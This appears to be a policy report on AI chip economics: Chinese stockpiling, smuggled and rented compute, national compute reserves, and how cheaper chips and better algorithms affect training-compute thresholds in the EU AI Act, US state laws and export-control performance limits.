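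Switching to domestic chips was slow because moving software off Nvidia hardware takes about three months and a lot of engineering, and because few domestic chips were available. American officials thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2025). *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that in November 2026 SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, was running at 98% of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips.

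By then Tencent could run inference on what one executive called a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. But *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Lau expected the next Hunyuan model to take longer to train because of the rule Washington had issued two days before. Whatever remained of Tencent's stock was evidently too small to train that model on schedule.

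Training runs are much larger than in 2023, so a stockpile that could train several model generations then might not be enough for one now. Tencent's old chips probably still work. They gave the company time to make its inference efficient enough for domestic hardware, which is useful but a much smaller benefit than Lau's statements implied.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

China obtained restricted chips through smuggling as well as legal stockpiling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of the country's computing power. At the median estimate, the smuggled chips had more than four times the computing power of the million H20s.

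Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and press reports allege were diverted. It scaled this total up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, and adjusted for false reports and for chips that never reached China. This gave a median of about 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese market by the amount each one sells, which gave a median of about 700,000.

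The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses. The detection rate comes from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of chips, but in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million of servers reached China. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could later find in Megaspeed's data centres.

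The estimated flow of smuggled chips tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 480,000 in 2025. The three-month H20 ban probably explains part of the rise, since the Financial Times traced more than $1 billion of smuggled chips to that period. About half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, then the newest generation, which would stay useful for longer than older chips.

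Companies could also rent computing power. An analyst at Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that foreign data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. A renter doesn't bear the chip's loss of value unless it signs a long contract, but the supplier's government can cut off the service.

In early November 2026, a spying scandal at Nvidia led Chinese companies to expect new American restrictions, so they hoarded contracts for foreign computing capacity instead of chips. One large cloud provider discussed locking in capacity, and others asked data centres to reserve it for them, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Four days after that report, a new rule required large foreign data centres to get an American licence before selling substantial computing power to Chinese customers.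 Bankers soon paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance.

The largest idle stockpile covered in this report was unplanned. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Beijing then withheld its approval. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

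The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had nearly as much computing power as all smuggled chips, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If their owners had had data centres for them, the chips could have earned about $2.2 billion a month before running costs, at the $5 an hour that SpaceX was asking for H200s that month. The owners may have lost nothing on paper, because H200 servers on the mainland cost about three times as much as a year earlier. But they can collect that gain only if the chips cross the border, and Nvidia has stopped shipping more.

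### Memory chips and dies

A finished AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A company can store these parts separately.

Before December 2024, American export rules covered advanced logic chips but not high-bandwidth memory, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Chinese companies could therefore buy memory for chips they planned to build later. The Congressional Research Service notes that Huawei also got logic dies by using other design firms to have TSMC make its Ascend AI chips, despite rules against it.

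A stored die probably falls behind about as fast as a finished chip, because its design is fixed. Memory should fall behind more slowly, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth improves much less each year than peak speed. A manufacturer can also put stored memory beside a newer die, if the die supports that type of memory.

AI processors and their high-bandwidth memory are useless without each other, so a stockpile's value depends on which is scarcer. In China that now seems to be memory. The Bloomberg survey found the bottleneck shifting from computing power to high-bandwidth memory, and Beijing reportedly pressed Washington in 2025 to relax its memory controls. This makes the H20 look like a better purchase than its arithmetic speed suggests, because it came with high-bandwidth memory, while its planned replacement had to use a slower type to comply with export rules.

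### Did buyers act as if chips age fast?

In most respects, companies stockpiled as theory predicts for a good that loses value quickly. The largest reported stock was about a year's supply, far short of the 30 periods' worth of oil that is optimal in Nichols and Zeckhauser's model. Companies bought shortly before each rule and put the chips to work, which is consistent with the buy-early condition when prices fall quickly. But they could hardly have bought earlier for a rule that nobody yet expected, and they may have lacked the money for a larger stock. Nvidia had also promised Chinese regulators only a year's supply.

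Tencent's spending in 2026 is better evidence, because Lau publicly predicted prices. He told analysts in November that equipment would stay expensive through 2027 and become much cheaper in 2028, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Yet Tencent's capital spending that quarter was more than six times its level a year earlier.

A company that expects a large fall in chip prices can still have good reason to buy now if prices will stay level for a year first. Owning a chip for that year costs only interest and wear, or 15% of its price on the figures used earlier, while a chip in use earned 38% of its price in its first year in the worked example. The case for buying weakens late in 2027, when a new chip would soon lose value in the 2028 price fall. Tencent expects to cut its spending after 2027, as a buyer who takes depreciation seriously would.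 But its managers also wanted investors to believe that the heavy spending would end, so the forecast may be optimistic.

Buyers misjudged at least one chip, the RTX Pro 6000D. Companies avoided it in 2025 because they thought it too expensive for its speed, although some had planned to order tens of thousands. Chinese regulators then told them to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025). Kwon (2026) reported in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* that by October 2026 Nvidia had discontinued the card and its price in China had doubled. A company that bought it in 2025 would have gained more from the shortage than it lost from the card's age.

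The same companies are now trying to buy the RTX Pro 5500, which performs about as well as the card they turned down. Chinese orders have passed 6 million, at about $11,400 each, but Nvidia can make at most 3 million next year for the whole world. It has told some customers to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Buyers who expect to get a tenth of their order have a good reason to order ten times as many as they want, so these orders are a poor guide to how many chips they want to hold. The $16 billion of H20 orders in 2025 may also have included some padding.

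The Chinese cases can't show how well a stockpile works without other supplies, because every large company was also buying and renting chips, and perhaps using smuggled ones, which none would admit. There is also no comparable group of companies that faced the same rules without hoarding.

### National reserves

Governments have mostly used the word "stockpile" for chips they intend to run. In February 2025, South Korea's acting president, Choi Sang-mok, said the country would secure 10,000 advanced GPUs within the year, according to *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs* (Lim, 2025). Officials hoped to buy H100s and H200s through a partnership with private companies. The country had owned about 2,000 H100s at the end of 2023.

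South Korea faced no embargo, and the rules the US had just proposed would have placed almost no restrictions on it. Choi spoke of keeping up in a race between nations, but the plan was too small for that aim, since 10,000 H100s were well under 1% of OpenAI's computing power by the end of 2025.

The plan would do more for Korean researchers who had no chips, provided the chips were used immediately. The government was also speeding up a national computing centre due to open in 2027. Leaving the chips idle until it opened would cost about $113 million in the first year, as in the worked example.

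On 26 May 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress to propose "strategic compute", a supply of computing power that the government would control (Lehane, 2026). He compared it with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, which protects the United States against interruptions in its oil supply, but acknowledged "distinctions" between the two.

Lehane's proposal avoids some of the weaknesses of a warehouse full of chips because it includes data centres, power and trained operators, and he wants the supply to be "refreshable". He asks Congress to look beyond "a one time funding request", but does not say how often the government should replace the chips or what this would cost. The letter cites a New York Times report that the White House had approved $9 billion for spy agencies to catch up on AI. If all of that went on chips, keeping them level with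 new technology would take about $3 billion a year at the 33.5% loss rate used earlier for arms races.

His main argument also differs from the argument for storing oil. He writes that new models appear within months but installing computers takes much longer, so the government has to secure capacity before it needs it. His example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model because it was already installed. That is a good reason to own a modern computer and use it every day, but a weaker one to hold spare capacity for an emergency. OpenAI sells the models that such computers would run, so it would gain from either use.

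Seven weeks earlier, Major Katherine Carroll of the US Space Force had argued against stockpiling in an article for The Hill, republished by QOSHE as *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026). She thinks a military reserve would sit idle between crises, raise prices for commercial buyers and still might not be large enough. She prefers contracts that let the military take over commercial data centres in an emergency, modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which the military can call on airlines' planes without owning them.

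This would solve most of the depreciation problem, because commercial owners already replace their chips to stay competitive, and the chips earn money between emergencies. Carroll cites an estimate that companies spent $320 billion on AI hardware in 2025, many times what a government reserve is likely to cost.

Secrecy makes this difficult, because classified work now has to run in government-controlled buildings, while commercial data centres have weaker physical security and may employ foreign nationals. Carroll would rely on software to keep the data separate and erase it afterwards, but concedes that such controls can fail. She thinks the risk may be worth taking if using commercial data centres lets the military retrain a critical model in days instead of weeks.

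The contracts would also have to specify which customers lose computing power when the government recalls it. In a crisis, cloud customers would want that power as badly as the military would, and many would have long-term contracts for it. The government would probably have to pay an annual fee for the right of recall, though that should cost much less than owning idle chips.

A country can rely on such contracts only if the data centres are within its own jurisdiction. Chinese companies had contracts for capacity in Malaysia and elsewhere, and an American rule put much of it at risk within days. For a government that depends on foreign cloud companies, chips at home may be worth owning even though they lose value.

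## Rules triggered by the computation used in training

New chips reduce the value of a stockpile and make any fixed amount of computation cheaper. Governments have to take this into account because the European Union and three American states now have laws with training-compute thresholds.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of these laws. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, those that can do many kinds of task, apply to models with "systemic risk". A model is legally presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Its maker then has to notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and guard against cyberattack, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* explains. The European Parliamentary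 Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives August 2025 as the start date for these rules and August 2026 as the start date for their enforcement.

The American laws use a threshold ten times as high, 10^26 FLOP. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the American use of high FLOP thresholds to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model above the threshold or has started training one they intend to take past it. Computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold, along with the original run. Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a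 safety framework.

New York and Illinois copied these definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common template for the states. The table also includes the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed federal proposal.

| Rule | Training compute | Money test for the heavier duties | Status | Who can change the number |
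|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None | Enforceable since August 2026 | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | In force from January 2027 | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Signed July 2026, yearly audits from 2028 | Legislature |
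| FRONTIER Act (July version) | 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over three years | Bill, since revised | Commerce Department, upwards only |

The FRONTIER Act would also create a top tier for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that another 2026 federal draft applied a revenue test to every frontier developer, not only the large ones.

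*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress had three serious bills before it by 4 December: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing their own rules on many of the same issues. The states' 10^26 threshold will therefore probably matter for some time, whatever Congress does.

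### What it costs to reach 10^25 FLOP

An operation counts the same on any chip. A training run of 10^25 FLOP passes the EU's threshold whether the developer uses V100s from 2018 or Rubin chips, so obsolescence affects only how long the run takes and how much it costs.

The next table shows this calculation for three generations, assuming 16-bit arithmetic at 40% of peak speed. The rents are the advertised medians from early November 2026.

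| Chip | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Rent per hour | Total cost | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 22.3 million | $1.94 | $43 million | 93 days |
| H100 | 7.0 million | $3.92 | $28 million | 29 days |
| B200 | 2.8 million | $7.99 | $22 million | 12 days |

The run costs about half as much on B200s as on A100s. The B200 needs only an eighth of the chip-hours, but it rents for four times as much per hour, which offsets much of its technical advantage.

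The costs would all be a third higher if the 40% figure were 30%. A developer who trained with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the costs, but the operation count under the American laws would be the same, because they count integer and floating-point operations alike and don't adjust for precision.

The cost of the same run has also changed a great deal over time, even on a single chip model. The next table gives this cost on H100s at the rents from earlier sections.

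| Date | H100 rent per hour | Cost of 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 (one-year contract) | $21 million |
| October 2025 | $1.70 (one-year contract) | $12 million |
| April 2026 | $2.40 (one-year contract) | $17 million |
| October 2026 | $2.74 (transactions) | $19 million |

The run's cost fell with the H100's rent until October 2025, and the 2026 shortage then reversed most of the fall. The last row comes from a different index, so the comparison is approximate. B200 rents changed even more. The run would have cost about $6 million at the $2.31 an hour that Tunguz recorded in early March 2026, and about $26 million at the late-November price of $9.52. The cheapest time to cross the EU's threshold so far was probably just before the shortage.

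These changes would have mattered under SB 1047, the broader California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million "using the average market price of cloud compute at the start of training". On B200s, a run just over 10^26 would have cost about $64 million at the early March rent and $222 million at the November rent. The same model would have been exempt in the spring and covered in the autumn, though equally dangerous.

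New York's RAISE Act initially used a similar test. The version the governor first signed covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute to train, according to JD Supra. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a larger model's output trains a smaller one, if their compute cost more than $5 million. The amended text in the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* no longer includes either cost test or a separate rule for distilled models.

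A developer that already owns its chips doesn't pay rent, and at the worked example's electricity price, the electricity for 7 million H100-hours costs about $800,000. The owner of 10,000 H100s, as many GPUs as South Korea planned to buy in 2025, could cross the EU's threshold in a month and the American one in under ten months. The owner of 10,000 A100s would need three months to cross the EU's threshold and two and a half years to cross the American one. An old stockpile can therefore still produce a model that these laws cover, though reaching the American threshold may take too long for a developer in a hurry.

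### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Developers also need fewer FLOP each year to reach a given level of ability, because they find better training methods, model designs and data. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Epoch AI, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a fixed score on text-prediction tests halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

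The next table combines this estimate with the 41% yearly improvement in speed per dollar that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured.

| Years later | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | FLOP needed for the ability that 10^25 gave at the start | Cost of that ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10^25 | 100% |
| 1 | 71% | 3.5×10^24 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.3×10^24 | 6% |
| 3 | 36% | 4.4×10^23 | 1.6% |

The cost of reaching a given ability falls about fourfold a year, and better algorithms account for about three-quarters of that fall on a logarithmic scale. A chip shortage can temporarily push the price of FLOP back up, as it did in 2026, but programmers keep finding better algorithms. Both rates come from past data, and the data on algorithms ends in 2023, so the table gives only a rough idea of the present.

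As FLOP get cheaper, more developers can afford to pass a fixed threshold, and the law begins to cover models that are no longer near the frontier. Better algorithms cause the opposite error, because models trained with compute well below the threshold can gain abilities that once took 10^25 FLOP, and the law doesn't cover them. At the table's rates, matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP three years earlier would take less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

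Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), considered who benefits when training becomes more efficient in these ways. They found an "access effect", in which more developers can train a model of a given ability, and a "performance effect", in which every developer gets a better model for the same money. The performance effect lets the biggest spenders stay ahead while older abilities spread to everyone else.

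Their argument gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, a developer that spends a twentieth of what the leader spends can match the leader's present ability in about 2.2 years, assuming their methods are equally good. A follower that distils the leader's model could catch up much sooner, and a leader that keeps its methods secret could stay ahead longer.

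Pilz and his co-authors want the largest developers to share information about their models and test them for new risks, because these developers tend to reach new abilities first. They also want governments to prepare for dangerous abilities becoming widely available, by building defences or slowing the spread of the worst ones. A training-compute threshold is a reasonable way to identify the largest developers. It is much less useful once an ability has spread, because people can then train models that have it with far less compute than the threshold.

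### How many models cross the threshold

When EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, very few models were above it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March, took about 2×10^25 FLOP.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both are 90% intervals). It also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will grow every year.

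Epoch AI's counts fit this forecast so far. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10^25, and about two a month had appeared during 2024. If that pace continued, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast range.

Growth has probably been faster than that. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold in the following months. Counts also miss models whose developers don't publish how much computation they used, and developers have become more secretive about this. The chip shortage may have slowed smaller developers, though a bill of $20 million to $30 million is not a large obstacle for a well-funded company.

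A law that covers 150 models may still be workable if only a few dozen companies make them, since each company needs only one set of safety procedures. But the European Commission would have far more models to examine than in 2023, and most would be well behind the frontier. The EU's threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute when negotiators chose it, and it is now about a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

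### A first filter or a poor measure of risk

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend these rules as a first filter. They argue that training compute correlates with a model's abilities and risks, is easy to quantify, and is something outsiders can check. Unlike a test score, it can also be estimated before training starts. They concede that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use it only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would base decisions about safety measures on evaluations of the model itself.

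Similarly, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in the state's law, it has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover its model, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the thresholds are shortsighted as governments now use them and likely to fail to reduce risk. She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Newer small models often beat much larger old ones.

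She also points out that developers can improve a model without much training, for example by giving it tools or letting it reason for longer. Counting the operations is also hard, because a developer may combine several models or use one model to write the training data for another. SB 53 settles part of this by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition does not mention the computation used to write training data.

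The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hooker's strongest evidence is that compute is a bad measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler accept that it is an imperfect one. Hooker's examples are a serious problem for a law that can reach a dangerous model only through its FLOP count. Under the EU's law, the Commission can also decide to classify a smaller model as a systemic risk. The state laws can't reach smaller models in this way, because their definitions of a frontier model exclude any model below 10^26 FLOP. California and Illinois only encourage developers to report serious incidents with smaller models.

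California's lawmakers acknowledged the gap in SB 53's findings, where they warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may need further legislation.

### Raising the number

The simplest response to cheaper chips is to raise the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany pressed for this to ease the burden on local companies. He reported that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported revising the threshold.

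The Commission can amend the thresholds by itself, and Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, reports that in February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk. In the spring the Commission's website still described the threshold as under review, and Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to a change.

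A raised threshold soon goes out of date. Grok 4, released 28 months after GPT-4, took about 25 times as much computation to train. If the largest runs kept growing at that rate, they would grow tenfold in about 20 months, offsetting a tenfold rise in the threshold.

Raising the threshold also lets more models with dangerous abilities fall below it, and better algorithms already make that problem grow faster than the problem of covering harmless models. A regulator who wants to spare ordinary companies should raise the threshold as FLOP get cheaper, but one who wants to catch a particular dangerous ability should lower it as algorithms improve, even though it would then cover many more harmless models.

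The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the threshold but not lower it. The Under Secretary would review the threshold at least every two years, taking into account advances in "algorithmic and hardware efficiency". The ban on lowering it is strange for a law about catastrophic risk, because if a few thousand chips could one day train a model that helps make biological weapons, the Under Secretary would have no power to bring that model within the law.

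The states are even slower. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have let California's Attorney General adjust who counts as a large developer, according to a later California State Assembly analysis of SB 53. The Department of Technology can only make recommendations, and the first are due by January 2027. New York's first report with suggested changes covers the period to 2028, and the first under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is due by January 2029. By then, at the rates in the table, the FLOP needed for a given ability will have fallen more than tenfold since the governor signed the law.

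LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes a compromise in which the legislature writes a general definition and an agency keeps a more technical one up to date. Legislators often keep more control. For example, a 2025 federal bill would have let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would have taken effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

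### Ranking models against the frontier

A threshold could instead rise with the largest models, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. If Grok 4's training run is the largest, the threshold would be 5×10^25 FLOP.

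The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model poses systemic risk if it is among the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact. It presents the EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in training as an initial way to capture such models.

A moving threshold depends on knowing how much computation the leader used, and the leader may not disclose it. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still had the largest training run on Epoch AI's list a year later, more likely because companies had stopped publishing such figures than because they had stopped building larger models. When a developer starts training, it also can't be sure whether the law will cover the finished model, since a rival may release a larger one in the meantime.

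A more basic objection is that a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone builds a bigger one. A model that could help an amateur make a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when a relative threshold would no longer cover it. Relative thresholds limit the number of models a regulator has to watch, but the regulator stops tracking abilities that are spreading.

### Testing a developer's money

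The American laws keep the FLOP threshold and reserve the heavier duties for companies with high revenue. California's legislature raised the revenue test in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million while debating the bill. New York replaced a test based on compute spending with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Revenue is easy to check and doesn't depend on chip prices, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up with billions from investors and no product could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP and avoid the safety-framework rules until the year after its sales passed $500 million. The revenue test also doesn't cover small developers whose models are below the FLOP threshold, because it only exempts companies from the heavier rules.

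Spending on AI is closer to what matters. Representative Franklin, a supporter of the July FRONTIER Act, praised it in a statement published by Capitol Releases for covering companies with large investments in research and sparing start-ups. But the bill's large-developer rules would have applied only to companies with both high revenue and high spending, so a company that had spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would have avoided them.

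The bill counted spending when a company paid or incurred it, regardless of how its accounts spread the cost, so a company couldn't reduce its total by assuming that chips last six years. But it counted only the previous three years of spending. A company that trained on chips it had bought four years earlier would count its electricity and staff but not the chips, even though they still worked and made up most of the cost.

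### Testing the model itself

Capability tests address the danger most directly, and EU law already allows for them. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a provider above it can argue that its model isn't one. Under guidelines from July 2025, the provider must base this argument on the model's abilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Such arguments can remove the classification from the oldest and weakest models above 10^25 without moving the threshold.

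Such tests need expert staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. If the number of models above the threshold passes 100, the unit would have about one person for every three models, not counting the work of finding dangerous models below the threshold. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organisations for the checking, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

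Nobody can test a model before it exists, and a test can also miss abilities that appear only when a user gives the model better tools or instructions. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to look hard for such abilities. A FLOP threshold is therefore still useful alongside tests, because a government can ask a company how much computation it plans to use months before there is a model to test.

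## Rules triggered by chips and clusters

Rules about hardware, unlike rules that count FLOP, depend on speed, and a chip that looked fast when officials chose the limit looks slow a few years later. The most developed rules of this kind are the American export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces.

### How the rules measure a chip

BIS rates chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula as

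TPP = 2 × M × b,

where M is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits in each number. One such step is a multiplication followed by an addition, so 2 × M is the chip's peak speed in trillions of FLOP/s. The H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. At 16 bits it runs half as fast and the result is the same. For chips where the results differ, BIS uses the highest. The B300 scores about 56,000 because of its speed at 4 bits, although at 8 bits it would score only about 40,000.

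A limit on TPP alone would be easy to avoid. A designer could divide the H100's silicon among four small chips with a TPP of about 4,000 each, and a buyer could wire them together. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. The four small chips would have the same density as the H100, about 19.

Neither measure includes memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory based on its bandwidth per square millimetre, but only when it ships separately from a logic chip.

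### The limits from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Limit | Effect on chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of at least 4,800, together with links to other chips of at least 600 GB/s | Covers the A100 and H100, but not the A800 and H800, which have slower links |
| October 2023 | TPP of at least 4,800 whatever the links, and lower TPP at high density | Covers the A800 and H800, but not the H20 |
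| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Stops H20 sales until July |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips with TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Opens a route for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips in data centres that give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP | Covers rented computing power abroad |

The lower limits introduced from 2023 onward meant that by early 2025 a chip needed a licence if it had a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall short of both conditions, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

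These measures leave out memory bandwidth. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's TPP but about a fifth more memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wanted H20 sales stopped, estimated that the chip was 20% faster than the H100 at inference. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the limits.

IFP also argued that the sales were already illegal under another rule, which bars the use of American chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain speed. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would reach that speed. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million, so they would have had to spread them across almost 500 separate data centres to comply. Soon after IFP published this, the US government told Nvidia that the exports broke the supercomputer rule. A limit on clusters therefore stopped the H20, even though it met every limit on individual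 chips.

The H200 rule of January 2026 used memory bandwidth as a criterion. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) lists the conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. The seller must certify that the exports will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users. The seller's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments of that product to American users. That cap stops growing once American buyers move to newer chips, so the rule tightens as the product ages.

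Few H200s reached China. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. Deliveries lagged even though the head of BIS pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 had to stay outside the mainland.

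BIS still presumes it will refuse exports to Chinese companies' operations in other countries, but its rules count Hong Kong as part of China. This may explain why so many H200s ended up in Hong Kong.

Nvidia stopped the sales itself in November. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H100's generation to China in the third quarter and expected to sell no more. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, so the reported figure of 600,000 in Hong Kong is too high unless Nvidia sold most of them in other quarters. The chips had travelled through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff on them, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

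### How a fixed sales limit tightens

Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the fastest chip on sale in the United States, then the B300, with the fastest one Nvidia could sell to China. Under the limits in force in 2025, the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. Permission to sell the H200 cut this to 3.54 times. The gap would also have been 3.54 times under the original 2022 limits, because the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China under those limits, had the same TPP as the H200.

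Their study ends before Rubin. The next table extends the comparison, using Rubin's advertised 4-bit speed.

| End of year | Fastest Nvidia chip | TPP | Multiple of the H20 | Multiple of the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | 15,800 | 7 | 1 |
| 2024 | B200 | 40,000 | 17 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | B300 | 56,000 | 24 | 3.5 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 140,000 | 59 | 9 |

The limit that the H20 was built to fit did not change over these three years, but relative to the best chip it became almost nine times as strict. A government that chose this limit to keep a rival seven times behind would now be keeping that rival 59 times behind, without having decided to. Each year the seller loses more business and the forbidden chips look more ordinary, which makes it easier to argue for raising the limit.

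The TPP limit for unrestricted sales was 4,800 in October 2022, and the ceiling for case-by-case review was 21,000 in January 2026. If the two are comparable, the limit rose about 57% a year, close to the 62% yearly growth in peak speed that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured. The comparison is loose, because sales under the 2026 ceiling still need approval.

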